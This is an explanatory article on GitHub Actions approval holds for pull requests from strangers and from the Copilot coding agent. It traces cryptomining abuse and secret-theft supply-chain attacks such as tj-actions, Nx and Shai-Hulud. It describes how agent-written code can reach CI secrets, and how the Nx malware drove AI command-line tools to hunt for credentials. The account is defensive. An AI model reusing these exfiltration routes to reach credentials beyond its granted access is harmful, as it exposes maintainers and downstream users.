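# Holding CI workflow runs on agent pull requests until a human approves

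## What a CI run on a pull request can reach

Continuous integration, or CI, is the automated building and testing of each proposed change to a piece of software. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, people propose a change by opening a pull request, a page that compares the new code with the old and lets others comment before the change is merged into the project. GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, normally starts testing as soon as the pull request is opened. For some pull requests, however, GitHub prepares the tests but doesn't start them until a person with permission to change the repository agrees. GitHub introduced this hold in 2021 for pull requests from strangers. Since 2025 it has also applied the hold to pull requests from its own coding agent, Copilot, which takes a written task, works on it in the background and opens a pull request with the result.

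A test run executes the pull request's code, often on a machine where that code can reach passwords and access keys. A team might therefore hold the run until a human approves it, even though the tests are meant to catch bad code.

### How a run works

A team defines its CI in workflow files in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory. Each file lists the events that start the workflow and the jobs it runs. Workflows that test proposed changes usually start on the `pull_request` event. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, such a workflow starts by default when someone opens a pull request, adds commits to it or reopens it, and it runs on a trial merge of the change into the target branch.

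A run is one execution of a workflow. Each job in the run goes to a runner, a machine that carries out the job's steps in order. Because the steps share that machine, one step can build the program and the next can test it. GitHub supplies runners that are clean, short-lived virtual machines. A team can also connect its own machines, known as self-hosted runners.

A job that needs to authenticate can use two kinds of credential. The first is the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the job act on the repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. In a new repository under a personal account, the token can only read the code and packages by default, but a more permissive setting also lets it write.

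The second kind is a secret, which is a credential that the team has stored with the CI service, such as a cloud provider's access key. A team can store secrets for a whole organization, for one repository, or for an environment, which is a named target such as "production" with its own access rules. GitHub's *Secrets* states that GitHub Actions can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it.

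### Testing a change means executing it

By the time CI reports a result on a pull request, the runner has usually executed code that nobody has reviewed. A reviewer can read a change without running it, but a test suite has to load the project's code and call it. Installing a package or building the program before the tests can also run scripts that came with the change. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* lists build and test commands, configuration files and dependencies among the places where such code can run, and adds that it can run without an obvious build step.

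For example, the repository for a small web service that keeps files in cloud storage might have a workflow with two jobs. The `test` job runs several hundred quick tests against a fake storage bucket in the runner's memory. The `cloud-test` job runs a few tests against a real bucket, using a cloud credential from the repository's secrets. Both jobs load the same helper file, which prepares the storage before each test.

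Now a pull request changes the helper to empty the storage first, because leftover files have been interfering with the tests. This clears some memory in `test`, but in `cloud-test` it deletes everything in the real bucket if the credential allows deletion. If the team has carelessly given the credential access to the bucket with customers' files, a clumsier version of the helper could empty that one too.

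Nobody in this story meant any harm, but a malicious author would have the same access, because code in the helper can do whatever the job can do, including use or disclose the credential. The pull request would still show nothing more alarming than an edit to a test helper. GitHub hides secrets that a job prints to its log, but it doesn't guarantee that this works for every transformed version of a secret, and hiding a key in the log doesn't stop code from using it.

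Splitting the work into two jobs helps because `test` never requests the cloud credential. But GitHub warns in its security guide that jobs in one workflow can compromise each other, for instance when one job writes files that a later one processes. The split is also defined only in the workflow file, so a pull request that can change that file could remove the split.

### Fork, branch and `pull_request_target`

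What a pull request's code can reach in a CI run depends on where the pull request comes from and which trigger starts the run. An outsider works from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account, and opens a pull request from there. A team member with write access (permission to push to the repository) usually pushes a branch to the repository itself and opens the pull request from that branch. The `pull_request_target` trigger also responds to pull requests, but it runs the workflow of the base repository (the one that would receive the change) with that repository's credentials.

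The table gives the current defaults. The entries for forks and `pull_request_target` follow GitHub's guidance on that trigger. The entries for branches in the same repository also draw on RunsOn, a runner vendor whose documentation states the rule more directly than GitHub's does.

| What the run gets | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request`, from a branch in the same repository | `pull_request_target` |
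|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow file and code | The pull request's version | The pull request's version | The default branch's version |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read-only | Read, plus write if the settings or the workflow file grant it | Read, plus write if the settings or the workflow file grant it |
| Repository and organization secrets | None | Those that the workflow file includes | Those that the workflow file includes |
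| Environment secrets | None | If the environment's rules admit pull request runs, and after any required review | If the environment's rules admit the default branch, and after any required review |

**From a fork**, the new helper runs in both jobs but can do little in either. `cloud-test` receives no credential, so it fails and leaves the bucket intact. An outsider can also edit the workflow file, and GitHub will run the edited version, but the edit can't give the run secrets and, as GitHub notes, typically can't give its token write access. Administrators of private repositories can loosen these limits with one setting that sends write tokens to runs from forks and another that sends them every secret.

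**From a branch in the same repository**, `cloud-test` gets its credential and the helper empties the bucket. The workflow file can't reliably limit this access either, because the run also takes that file from the pull request, and anyone with write access can edit it to change the token's permissions. GitHub says that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. The default therefore makes sense for human colleagues. RunsOn explains it by the author's existing write access, which means the run gives the author nothing they couldn't already get.

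**Through `pull_request_target`**, the outcome depends on how the workflow is written. By default, both the workflow file and the code come from the repository's default branch, so both jobs would run the old helper with full credentials and leave the new one untested. The trigger, introduced in August 2020, was meant for other purposes. GitHub (2020) acknowledged that its limits on forks had made common chores, such as labelling or commenting on a pull request, very difficult. A workflow that only attaches a label needs a token with write access but doesn't need to run the contributor's code.

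A team that wants `cloud-test` to work for outsiders may switch the trigger to `pull_request_target` to get the cloud credential, then have the workflow fetch the pull request's code and run the tests on it. The outsider's code then runs where it can reach the credential. GitHub calls this pattern a "pwn request" and traces multiple supply-chain compromises to it. Other triggers that run with secrets can create the same risk. A common one is `workflow_run`, which starts a second workflow after a first has run. If the second workflow executes files that the first produced from a fork's code, the fork's code can reach the second workflow's secrets.

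GitHub has narrowed this third route several times. Since 8 December 2025, the workflow file has always come from the default branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Before that, a pull request aimed at an older branch could start that branch's outdated workflow, including flaws the team had already fixed on the default branch. Runs under this trigger can read the default branch's cache (files that CI saves to speed up later runs) but can't write to it unless the workflow requests write access. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that the trigger would be blocked in public repositories from that date unless a policy explicitly allows it.

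The December 2025 change also affected which runs can get an environment's secrets. GitHub now checks an environment's branch rules against the reference on which the run executes, which for a `pull_request` run is the trial merge rather than the name of the branch the author pushed. The team in the example could therefore move its cloud credential into an environment that admits only the default branch, and no `pull_request` run could get it, whoever opened the pull request. The same rule would still admit a `pull_request_target` run, because that counts as the default branch.

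The table covers only the credentials that GitHub gives a run, but a run may also reach things through the machine it uses. GitHub's own runners are isolated and disappear after use, so they hold little for a run to find or to damage for later. A self-hosted runner may stay in service for months on a company's internal network, with keys on its disk. GitHub warns that untrusted code can compromise such a machine persistently, and advises that public repositories should almost never use one. The column for forks greatly understates the risk on a self-hosted runner, because a read-only token is little protection if the helper can reach an internal database directly.

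### Where a coding agent falls

An agent's pull request could come by any of these routes. Copilot uses the second, pushing to a branch in the same repository. This is either the branch of an existing pull request where somebody has called on Copilot or a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. GitHub restricts the agent's credentials so that it can make only simple pushes and can't approve or merge a pull request.

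Those restrictions apply to the agent but not to the code it writes. When CI runs that code, the code has access to the job's token and secrets, which may allow far more than the agent's own credentials. The default makes sense for colleagues with write access, because they could read the secrets anyway. But GitHub has deliberately given Copilot much less access, and an automatic run would give Copilot's code the access that Copilot itself lacks. GitHub warns administrators who let Copilot's runs start on their own that unreviewed code from the agent may gain write access to the repository or get at its secrets.

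GitHub's defences against pull requests from forks don't cover those from within the same repository. GitHub says this is also true of its new 2026 check, which stops the standard checkout step from fetching a pull request's code under `pull_request_target`. The underlying problem is that, by default, everyone with write access can trigger workflows as well as contribute code (GitHub, 2026).

The secrets therefore need some other protection from an agent's code. One option is to treat the agent's pull requests as though they came from a fork, as GitHub already does for Dependabot, its bot for updating a project's dependencies. According to RunsOn, Dependabot also pushes branches to the same repository, but its `pull_request` runs get a read-only token and only the secrets that the team has stored specifically for Dependabot. This needs no human attention, but in the example `cloud-test` would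 fail on every one of the agent's pull requests until someone stored a credential for it, and the agent's code could then reach that credential. For Copilot, GitHub chose to hold the run until a person approves it. The full set of tests can then run with its usual credentials, and safety depends on the person who approves the run.

### Run approval and merge approval

That person gives a run approval, which lets held jobs start but doesn't accept the code. It is easy to mistake for the more familiar approval of the code itself. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes the procedure for outsiders' pull requests. Someone with write access opens the list of changed files, checks that they are comfortable running the workflows on them, paying special attention to changes in the workflow directory, and presses a button. On a Copilot pull request, the button reads "Approve and run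 workflows".

A merge approval is a reviewer's judgement that the code is good enough to join the project, and a team can require one or more of them before anyone merges. Approving a CI run is a separate judgement about whether the code is safe to run. Sloppy code that fails half its tests may be safe to run, and running it is a good way to find its faults. The new helper empties the storage before each test, which a reviewer might well accept as a sensible idea, but it is dangerous to run with access to that credential.

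The rules for who can approve a workflow run and who can approve a merge also differ. Microsoft's training material *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that a user with write permission can start the workflows, but the person who requested the pull request can't approve it for merging. Only users with write access can give the agent work. Under these rules, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can let its tests run but needs a colleague to approve the merge.

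GitHub Actions has a third kind of approval, which applies to environments. A team can make a job that needs an environment's secrets wait for a designated reviewer. This works like a run approval, but for a single job. The team in the example could use it to let `test` start at once while `cloud-test` waits.

The confusion is harmful because teams generally want test results before they decide on a merge, so the run comes first. A rule that two people must approve every merge protects the main branch but doesn't protect the secrets during the test run. Both reviewers may reject the new helper after it has already emptied the bucket.

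## Holding runs for strangers' pull requests, to 2021

Maintainers had to decide whether to run strangers' code long before GitHub added its hold. Some older CI systems built every pull request but withheld secrets from those that came from forks. Others built nothing from a stranger until a maintainer triggered the build with a comment.

### Earlier CI systems

Travis CI, a hosted CI service, at first withheld secrets from every pull request. Sarnacki (2013), in *Secure Environment Variables Now Available in Pull Requests*, explained that an attacker could submit a change that runs `printenv`, which prints all of a job's variables, including secrets. But Travis CI's own developers often opened pull requests from branches in the same repository, and some projects couldn't run their full tests without credentials. On 10 June 2013, Travis CI started giving secrets to pull requests from the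 same repository. Pull requests from forks still get none, according to Travis CI's *Environment Variables*. GitHub Actions later made the same distinction between forks and same-repository branches.

CircleCI, a competitor, let each project choose whether to build pull requests from forks and whether to pass secrets to those builds, which was off by default (CircleCI, 2019). CircleCI's *Security advisory* explains that with both settings on, anyone who opens a pull request from a fork can read every secret in the project's environment, because they control the configuration file that the build follows. One example is a token for publishing packages to npm, the JavaScript package registry. Even if the project uses the token only to publish releases, every fork's build receives it, and an attacker could use it to publish malicious versions.

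A stranger's code still runs when secrets are withheld from it. That matters more to a project that tests on its own machines, as many did with Jenkins, an open-source CI server. Jenkins' *GitHub Pull Request Builder* documents a plugin that responded to a pull request from an unknown author with a comment: "Can one of the admins verify this patch?" An administrator could reply "test this please" for a single run, "ok to test" to accept the pull request for testing, or "add to whitelist" to trust the author from then on. The plugin's changelog lists these phrases under version 1.4, without a date. The developers of Django, a web framework, were using "test this please" by about 2015, while tests ran automatically on pull requests from their trusted contributors.

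In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, a member of the project's organization could comment `/ok-to-test` on an outsider's pull request to make the test system treat it as trusted. The command already existed in June 2018, when Kubernetes contributors drafted *New label for trusted PR identification* (2018). They wanted a label to record the decision so that their tools didn't have to search every comment for it, and they added one that October.

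Microsoft, which owns GitHub, added a similar control to its CI service, Azure Pipelines, in 2019. Until then, any pull request on GitHub could start a build there. Microsoft's *Azure Pipelines* update called this risky because nobody had reviewed the code. A new setting made builds wait until an owner or collaborator commented `/azp run`, which also delayed the team's own pull requests. Two updates later, *Azure Boards and Azure Pipelines GitHub Integration Improvements* announced an option to build the team's pull requests automatically and require the comment only for outsiders.

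### Mining on other people's pull requests

At the start of 2021, GitHub Actions withheld secrets from forks but had no equivalent of these comments. A stranger could open a pull request that added a workflow file, and GitHub would immediately run that file on a free machine.

This was useful to cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by doing large amounts of computation and profit most when someone else provides the computer. The market value of cryptocurrencies had also risen from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, according to LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI*. LayerCI, a CI vendor, argued that this rise had made attacking free services a full-time job.

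The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto-mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure* described the method in April 2021. An attacker forked a legitimate repository, added a malicious workflow and opened a pull request against the original. Opening the pull request was enough to start the miner, even if the owner never accepted it. Justin Perdok, a Dutch security engineer, told The Record that he had seen a single attack start up to 100 miners. He had also found an account that had opened hundreds of malicious pull requests. On 2 April, he had reported an attack on his own repository in a post that Security Affairs reproduced.

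Another victim, the developer Tib, gave a more detailed account in *Crypto-mining attack in my GitHub actions through Pull Request*. He received a pull request titled "Update actions" on a repository of CI examples that nobody had starred. The pull request deleted all his workflows and added a new one, which started 20 jobs at once. Each job decoded a block of scrambled text into commands and downloaded a mining program, which was set to run for up to four hours. The attacker restarted the jobs several times by closing and reopening the pull request. Tib stopped them within about seven minutes. The attacker's account disappeared soon afterwards, and GitHub later told Tib that it had flagged the account itself.

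It isn't certain when these attacks began. The Record wrote that a French software engineer reported the first one in November 2020. Tib is French and appears to be that engineer, but the mining program he caught had a build date of 3 February 2021. *Cryptominers flooding GitHub*, a press roundup by Jennings from April, also placed Tib's report about two months earlier, which fits February. Miners had reached GitHub by autumn 2020, but in the campaign Jennings cites from that time, the operators used their own projects and sent no pull requests. They created 51 GitHub projects that imitated well-known software, then ran about 30,000 mining sessions in three days in the builds of those projects and of matching ones on Docker Hub, a service for sharing packaged software.

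In April 2021, Tib and a reader, Michael Schierl, found a likely reason why attackers used other people's repositories. GitHub's free plan let one user run 20 jobs at a time. When the two of them tested how this limit applied to pull requests, the jobs counted against the account that received the pull request, so each new victim gave the attacker another 20 machines. Schierl had assumed that the jobs counted against the person who submitted it.

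Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robbery on DevOps*, searched GitHub repositories and CI logs for the wallet addresses and mining servers that cryptocurrency miners have to specify. They found 1,974 cases on 11 mainstream CI platforms between 2014 and 2021, with revenue of only a little over $20,000 a month. Their method could find only miners who left such traces, so the true total was probably higher. They didn't count pull request attacks separately, which Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said were not the main way miners took computing time from GitHub.

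### Why GitHub held runs that had no secrets

The miners could do very little to the repositories they used. In the GitHub community forum thread *Crypto-mining attack in my github actions through pull request*, one user doubted that "attack" was the right word, since the script couldn't change the repository or use its credentials. GitHub had offered to run anybody's code, and somebody had sent it wasteful code. Another reply said that the attack was on GitHub, and that for the repository's owner it was closer to spam.

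The mining still affected the account's owner, because it used up the account's job allowance and delayed real tests. More seriously, GitHub acknowledged that its own measures against abuse might block the accounts and legitimate pull requests of people whose repositories the miners had used. Some owners restricted GitHub Actions themselves. In *Locking down Github Actions*, dated 5 April 2021, Davis (2021) told fellow developers of Pulp, a tool for managing software packages, that he had limited which actions their repositories could use and had turned GitHub Actions off in those that didn't need it.

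Withholding secrets could not stop the miners, because they wanted computing power. GitHub had to keep their jobs from starting, make them unprofitable or catch them early.

GitHub had been trying to catch cryptocurrency miners for some time. Friedman, whom Jennings quotes, called this a game of cat and mouse that also took up GitHub engineers' time. But he defended automatically running tests on outsiders' pull requests because it spared maintainers "the cognitive load of having to evaluate whether each contribution is CI-worthy". Within three weeks, GitHub was asking maintainers to make that evaluation for newcomers' contributions.

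Other providers restricted free access to CI instead. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* reported that GitLab, another code host, would ask new free users for a valid payment card from 17 May 2021. Microsoft had stopped giving new open-source projects free time on Azure Pipelines that February and pointed them to GitHub Actions. Travis CI planned to end its free tier. SourceHut, a small code host, began requiring a paid account for CI on 1 May. In *Cryptocurrency is an abject disaster*, DeVault (2021) expected this change to affect about half of SourceHut's users.

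In 2022, Li and colleagues published a technical solution that would have required no action from maintainers or contributors, but GitHub had needed one in April 2021. Their system adds small delays to a job that slow mining far more than ordinary building and testing. In their evaluation, it made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of CI jobs ran less than 10% slower.

### The change of 22 April 2021

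On 22 April GitHub announced that a maintainer would have to approve workflow runs for first-time contributors. When someone opened their first pull request to a repository from a fork, they saw a message that their workflows were waiting, and any collaborator with write access could approve the runs. The rule applied to every public repository, and at first nobody could opt out.

GitHub also began acting against the account that hosted the fork, instead of the account that had received the pull request, when it judged a run to be abusive. This probably mattered as much to honest maintainers as the hold did, since they no longer risked losing their accounts over a stranger's miner.

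The hold was well suited to stopping the miners because they needed many jobs to start immediately, and each run now needed someone else's approval. A maintainer also didn't need much expertise to refuse a pull request like Tib's, which deleted every workflow and added a block of unreadable text.

Each approval covered only the current commit, so someone had to approve again if the contributor pushed another. GitHub didn't give a reason in its announcement, but Murrell's bug report to the Jenkins project shows the risk of approving only once. He was using a Jenkins option that ignored pull requests from untrusted sources until someone started a build by hand. Once someone had inspected the first commit and started the build, Jenkins automatically built everything the contributor pushed later. An attacker could therefore submit something harmless, wait for approval and then add the miner.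 Murrell wanted Jenkins to require an explicit decision on every new commit, as GitHub did.

The hold offered limited protection because it applied only while GitHub counted the author as a first-time contributor. In a discussion published by Cloud Posse (2022), a practitioner complained that each user needed approval only once, and concluded that the feature prevented frivolous runs but didn't protect secrets. That fairly describes what GitHub had set out to do.

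Approval didn't release any secrets either, though some users had wanted it to. In a *Feature Request* on GitHub's forum, one user argued that maintainers already read a stranger's code before merging it, so a similar check could let the tests use credentials before the merge. GitHub's approval started the run but left the fork's usual limits in place. If a maintainer approved a miner by mistake, it used up only some of GitHub's computing time and some of the project's job allowance.

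### The API and the settings

GitHub released a test version of an approval API on 6 May 2021, two weeks after the hold began. It let a program approve a waiting run, so a maintainer no longer had to press the button. On 1 July GitHub added settings for when approval was required, which it said was a response to feedback. According to DVC (2023), which makes data management tools, one setting extended the hold to all outside collaborators. On 14 November 2022 GitHub added an optional approval requirement for forks of private repositories. This was for companies whose teams contribute to each other's code and want to review a change before it runs.

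As of 2026, the settings for pull requests from forks are these:

| Repository | Setting | Whose runs wait |
|---|---|---|
| Public | First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | Newcomers to the repository who also have new GitHub accounts |
| Public | First-time contributors (the default) | All newcomers to the repository |
| Public | All external contributors | Everyone outside the project, including people who have contributed before |
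| Private | Require approval, on or off | If on, contributors who work from a fork without write access |

Maintainers still can't turn the hold off completely for a public repository. The weakest setting nearly does so for a project whose contributors mostly have established accounts, but it gives little protection against an attacker who has had an account for a while. Only the strictest setting continues to require approval after a contributor's first accepted change.

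An administrator can set the policy for a repository, an organization or an enterprise. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for more than 30 days. DVC pointed out that `pull_request_target` starts its workflow regardless of the approval policy, so GitHub does not hold the one kind of pull request run that can give a stranger's code real credentials.

### The first complaints, and a way round

Maintainers began complaining within a week of the change. On 29 April, Polat (2021) posted *GitHub actions restrictions* to the mailing list of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. He wrote that clicking through every pull request was tiring on large, active projects, that many maintainers had made the same complaint in a private feedback group, and that GitHub was pushing the burden of fighting miners onto maintainers.

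Gommers (2021) replied a few hours later in *GitHub actions restrictions* that this was a very small inconvenience in return for free CI. He remembered the months of pain caused when Travis CI withdrew almost all its support for open-source projects.

Gommers was right that GitHub was asking little of projects, at least compared with other providers. A click on a newcomer's pull request is less of a burden for a project than buying a paid plan or moving to another CI service. But Polat was right that the burden fell on volunteers. GitHub was using their attention to protect its own machines, and the projects that attracted the most newcomers had to supply the most. Neither of them had figures for how many runs were waiting or for how long, so we can't tell from their exchange how heavy the burden was for a project like SciPy.

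Polat also passed on a proposal to hold a run only if the pull request touched sensitive files, such as shell scripts or those in the `.github` directory. This would have caught the attack on Tib, because the attacker had to add a workflow file. Polat doubted that it would be enough, and he was right, because a miner can also be hidden in a test or a build script. Attackers would have had good reason to move it there if GitHub checked only the sensitive files.

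A developer, mheap, soon built much the same filter anyway and published it as an action (a reusable component for GitHub workflows) that approves waiting runs automatically. It runs on a schedule, every five minutes in the published example, and fetches the runs that need approval. The maintainer gives it a list of workflows it may approve and a list of dangerous files, to which it always adds the workflow directory. It approves a run only if its workflow is on the first list and its pull request edits nothing on the second.

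mheap didn't think GitHub had made a mistake. Any code that executes could start a miner, he wrote, and holding everything was the fastest fix. His complaint was that the hold also stopped pull requests that contained almost no code. His example was the plugin repository of OctoPrint, software for controlling 3D printers, which consists mostly of descriptions of plugins. The checks on such a change might confirm that the description is in the right format, and a maintainer would like to see that result before reading the pull request.

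The filter is sensible for a repository like that, because the few files that can execute anything are easy to list. A complete list is much harder to make in an ordinary software project. The storage helper in the earlier example isn't a workflow file and wouldn't look dangerous to most people, so the action would probably have approved the pull request that changed it. That matters little when the pull request comes from a fork, but the same filter would be far riskier on Copilot's runs, which can receive secrets.

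The action also needs a personal access token to approve runs on the maintainer's behalf, so the project has to store a new secret to save its maintainers some clicks. The action may not shorten the wait much either, because Tib noticed in June 2021 that GitHub could delay scheduled workflows, and that one due every 20 minutes sometimes ran only every hour or two.

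## How CI secrets were stolen, and what the hold missed, 2021 to 2025

GitHub's documentation still describes the approval rules for forks as a way to limit who can cause unexpected use of its machines. By 2025, though, the attacks that worried maintainers most targeted credentials. That September, a self-replicating program stole them through hundreds of JavaScript packages. In Decipher's *GitHub Aims to Improve npm Security After Malware Campaigns* (2025), Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, said people took this attack more seriously because it "stole infrastructure credentials" and didn't target cryptocurrency.

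A stolen credential can keep working for months after the CI job ends, while a cryptominer earns money only while the job runs. If the credential allows publishing, the attacker can put malicious code into a package that thousands of other projects install, and then steal credentials from some of those projects. GitHub (2026) describes the recent attacks as chains of this kind. In the three cases below, GitHub's approval rules didn't apply to the runs that leaked the secrets.

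### tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to a security advisory that Ecosyste.ms republishes. On 14 March 2025, an attacker altered the action to copy secrets from the runner's memory into the job's log, which anyone could read if the repository's logs were public. The malicious version stayed in place until the next day. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets that the malicious version could expose.

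Far fewer repositories are known to have exposed secrets than used the action. Endor Labs, a security company, estimated that 218 had done so (The Hacker News, 2025). The exposed secrets included a few dozen credentials for Docker Hub, npm and Amazon's cloud service, as well as GitHub access tokens. Only repositories that ran the action while the malicious version was in place could have lost secrets.

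The attack had started months earlier in SpotBugs, an open-source tool that looks for bugs in code. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, dates the start to November 2024. SecurityWeek summarizes Unit 42's findings in *Compromised SpotBugs Token Led to GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack* (2025). In late November, a SpotBugs maintainer who was having trouble with a CI process added a personal access token to a workflow. On 6 December, an attacker stole the token through a malicious pull request. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) notes that the workflow used `pull_request_target` and fetched and ran the pull request's code.

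The attacker didn't use the token until 11 March, when they gave another account write access to the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a workflow that leaked all of the repository's secrets. One of them belonged to a maintainer who also had access to reviewdog, a separate project whose actions other projects use. The attacker used that secret to alter a reviewdog action that `tj-actions` depended on, and through it gained access to `tj-actions`. They first targeted an open-source project of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. When that failed, they targeted everyone who used the `tj-actions` action.

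Run approval could have helped only at the start. If GitHub had held the SpotBugs run on 6 December, a maintainer could have read the change and refused it, but it never holds runs under `pull_request_target`. In March, the attacker was using credentials with write access, so the hold on strangers' runs didn't apply. The repositories that lost secrets on 14 March were running their own workflows. Even if somebody had had to approve each of those runs, they would have seen nothing wrong in the list of changed files, because the malicious code was in the action, which the pull request didn't touch.

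The attacker got into reviewdog by taking over an existing account, not by accepting an invitation, according to Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025). Investigators had at first suspected that reviewdog gave out write access too freely. StepSecurity, a company that sells CI protection, had reported that the project automatically invited contributors to a team with write access, which had 118 members at the time. The policy was still risky, because an attacker with any one member's credentials could change the project's actions.

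### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the project's own account of the attack.

The attackers stole one important credential from CI, the token Nx used to publish its packages. The larger losses came afterwards, on the computers of people who installed the malicious packages. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the packages searched for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They also tried to use AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini in the search, and posted what they found in public repositories under the victims' accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported 2,349 leaked credentials.

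The vulnerable workflow checked the format of pull request titles. It ran under `pull_request_target` and let outsiders run commands by putting them in a title. According to *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*, Nx introduced this workflow on 21 August. The team soon removed the flaw from its main branch, but the attacker opened a pull request against an outdated branch that still had it.

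Nx's repository still used an old GitHub default that gave workflows a token with write access to the repository. Strumpflohner writes that GitHub changed the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't update existing ones. The attacker used the write token to start the project's publishing workflow, which had access to the npm token.

As with SpotBugs, GitHub's rules let the workflow start without approval. It is less clear that requiring approval would have stopped this attack. GitHub tells approvers to inspect the changed files, but the harmful text was in the title. A maintainer might well have noticed a title full of commands, but could also have concluded that a workflow that only checks titles was safe to start.

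Nx now requires approval for every run by an external contributor, including those who have contributed before. That setting wouldn't have prevented the theft, because it doesn't apply to runs triggered by `pull_request_target`. Two other changes probably protect Nx's users better. The project replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, which lets a particular CI pipeline publish to npm without a long-lived token. It also now requires a person to confirm each release with two-factor authentication, so an attacker who controls a CI run can't publish alone.

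GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, soon found that two older branches still contained the vulnerable workflow after the first fix. It judged the impact limited because publishing now needed the second factor.

### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

The program Lorenc was talking about is called Shai-Hulud. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company learned of it on 14 September 2025. It spread through npm maintainers' accounts, adding scripts to their packages that ran on installation and searched for more credentials. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) notes that they included some published by CrowdStrike, a large security company.

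These figures count packages, so they don't show how many repositories lost CI secrets. But when the program found a GitHub credential, it pushed a workflow to other repositories that the credential could reach, and the workflow stole their secrets too, according to Decipher. By December, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) was describing several waves of attacks, which had become more targeted over time.

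The fork hold could not have stopped these workflows, because none of them required a pull request from a fork and each push appeared to come from a trusted maintainer. A hold that asked owners to approve unfamiliar workflows in their own repositories might have worked, since the request would have given them good reason to be suspicious. GitHub didn't introduce such a hold until July 2026, and it applies only to public-repository runs that GitHub identifies as potentially malicious (GitHub, 2026).

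### Three gaps in the hold

Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, collected all the open-source compromises from 2024 and 2025 that he could find and tried to determine how each attacker first got in. Of the 18 entries on his list, five began with phishing and another five with `pull_request_target` or a similar trigger. The second group includes SpotBugs, Nx and Ultralytics. An attacker later compromised Ultralytics again with a stolen publishing token.

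None of the causes he could establish was an ordinary `pull_request` run from a fork. This is weak evidence for the hold, because GitHub doesn't hold such runs for most returning contributors. The better explanation is that these runs have no secrets to steal.

GitHub exempts `pull_request_target` runs from approval because it considers the base branch trusted. But a workflow that responds to outsiders' pull requests usually handles something an outsider wrote, such as the code in the SpotBugs attack or the pull request title in the Nx attack. Valsorda concluded that nobody should use the trigger, and GitHub restricted it in 2026.

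Some projects had added their own approval step. GitHub Security Lab described a workflow that starts only after someone with permission has given the pull request a label such as "safe to test". Unlike GitHub's hold for forks, this approval gives a stranger's code access to secrets, so a mistaken approval can expose them. The Lab recommended it only as a temporary fix. The reviewer can miss something, and the contributor may push new code after the label is added but before the run starts.

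**People who have already contributed.** Under GitHub's default setting, someone stops being a first-time contributor once the project has merged any commit of theirs, even through somebody else's pull request. GitHub warns that a malicious user could meet this condition by getting a typo correction merged. GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the person whose action triggered the run, but it doesn't hold the run if both have already had a commit merged.

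This is probably the least serious gap for secrets. None of the three attacks relied on it, and in a public repository the usual limits on forks still apply to a returning contributor's runs. It matters much more on self-hosted runners, where GitHub advises projects to take precautions whatever approval setting they choose.

The hold relies on GitHub's record of who someone is, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's credential with write access. Requiring approval for all external contributors doesn't help, because GitHub treats the attacker as the maintainer. Attackers used stolen credentials this way in both the `tj-actions` chain and Shai-Hulud. This gap also makes the others more dangerous, since an attacker who steals a token through one badly written workflow can then act as an insider in every repository the token can access.

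### Dependabot's restricted runs

Shortly before the hold, GitHub introduced another way to protect secrets when its own bot, Dependabot, opens a pull request. These pull requests bring in new versions of other people's code, which the team probably hasn't read. To stop a compromised dependency from capturing secrets, GitHub announced in February 2021 that from 1 March it would treat workflow runs triggered by Dependabot as if they came from a fork. The runs would start at once, but with a read-only token and no secrets. The rule covered public and private repositories, whatever their settings.

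A hold would have been a poor fit for these pull requests. They often show little more than a changed version number, so the approver would have to find and read the dependency's code to learn anything useful. Withholding the secrets protects them even if nobody reviews that code. Since July 2026, Dependabot has also waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing a routine update, to give others time to notice a malicious release.

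The restriction broke some workflows. Tests that needed only the project's code and public packages still worked, but tests that used a stored credential failed, as did any step that wrote to the repository, such as one that added a label. A project that depended on private packages could fail before its tests ran, because CI needs a credential to download them. One user opened an issue titled "Dependabot cant read secrets anymore". A post on GitHub's forum, *Opt-in to allow writable tokens on Dependabot workflows*, requested a way to give these runs write access again.

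GitHub first suggested `pull_request_target` for workflows that needed secrets or a write token, and linked to advice on its risks. This was unfortunate given the later attacks on SpotBugs and Nx, although there is no sign that either project adopted the trigger because of Dependabot. GitHub then relaxed the restriction. GitHub's *Workflows triggered by Dependabot PRs will respect permissions key in workflows* (2021) said that from 11 October a workflow file could give the token more access, while the default stayed read-only. Later that autumn, GitHub began to supply Dependabot runs with the team's separate Dependabot secrets.

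On 9 December, GitHub tightened the rules for some less common Dependabot runs. It gave a read-only token and no secrets to runs triggered by deployment events, and to `pull_request_target` runs when Dependabot had created the branch that would receive the change.

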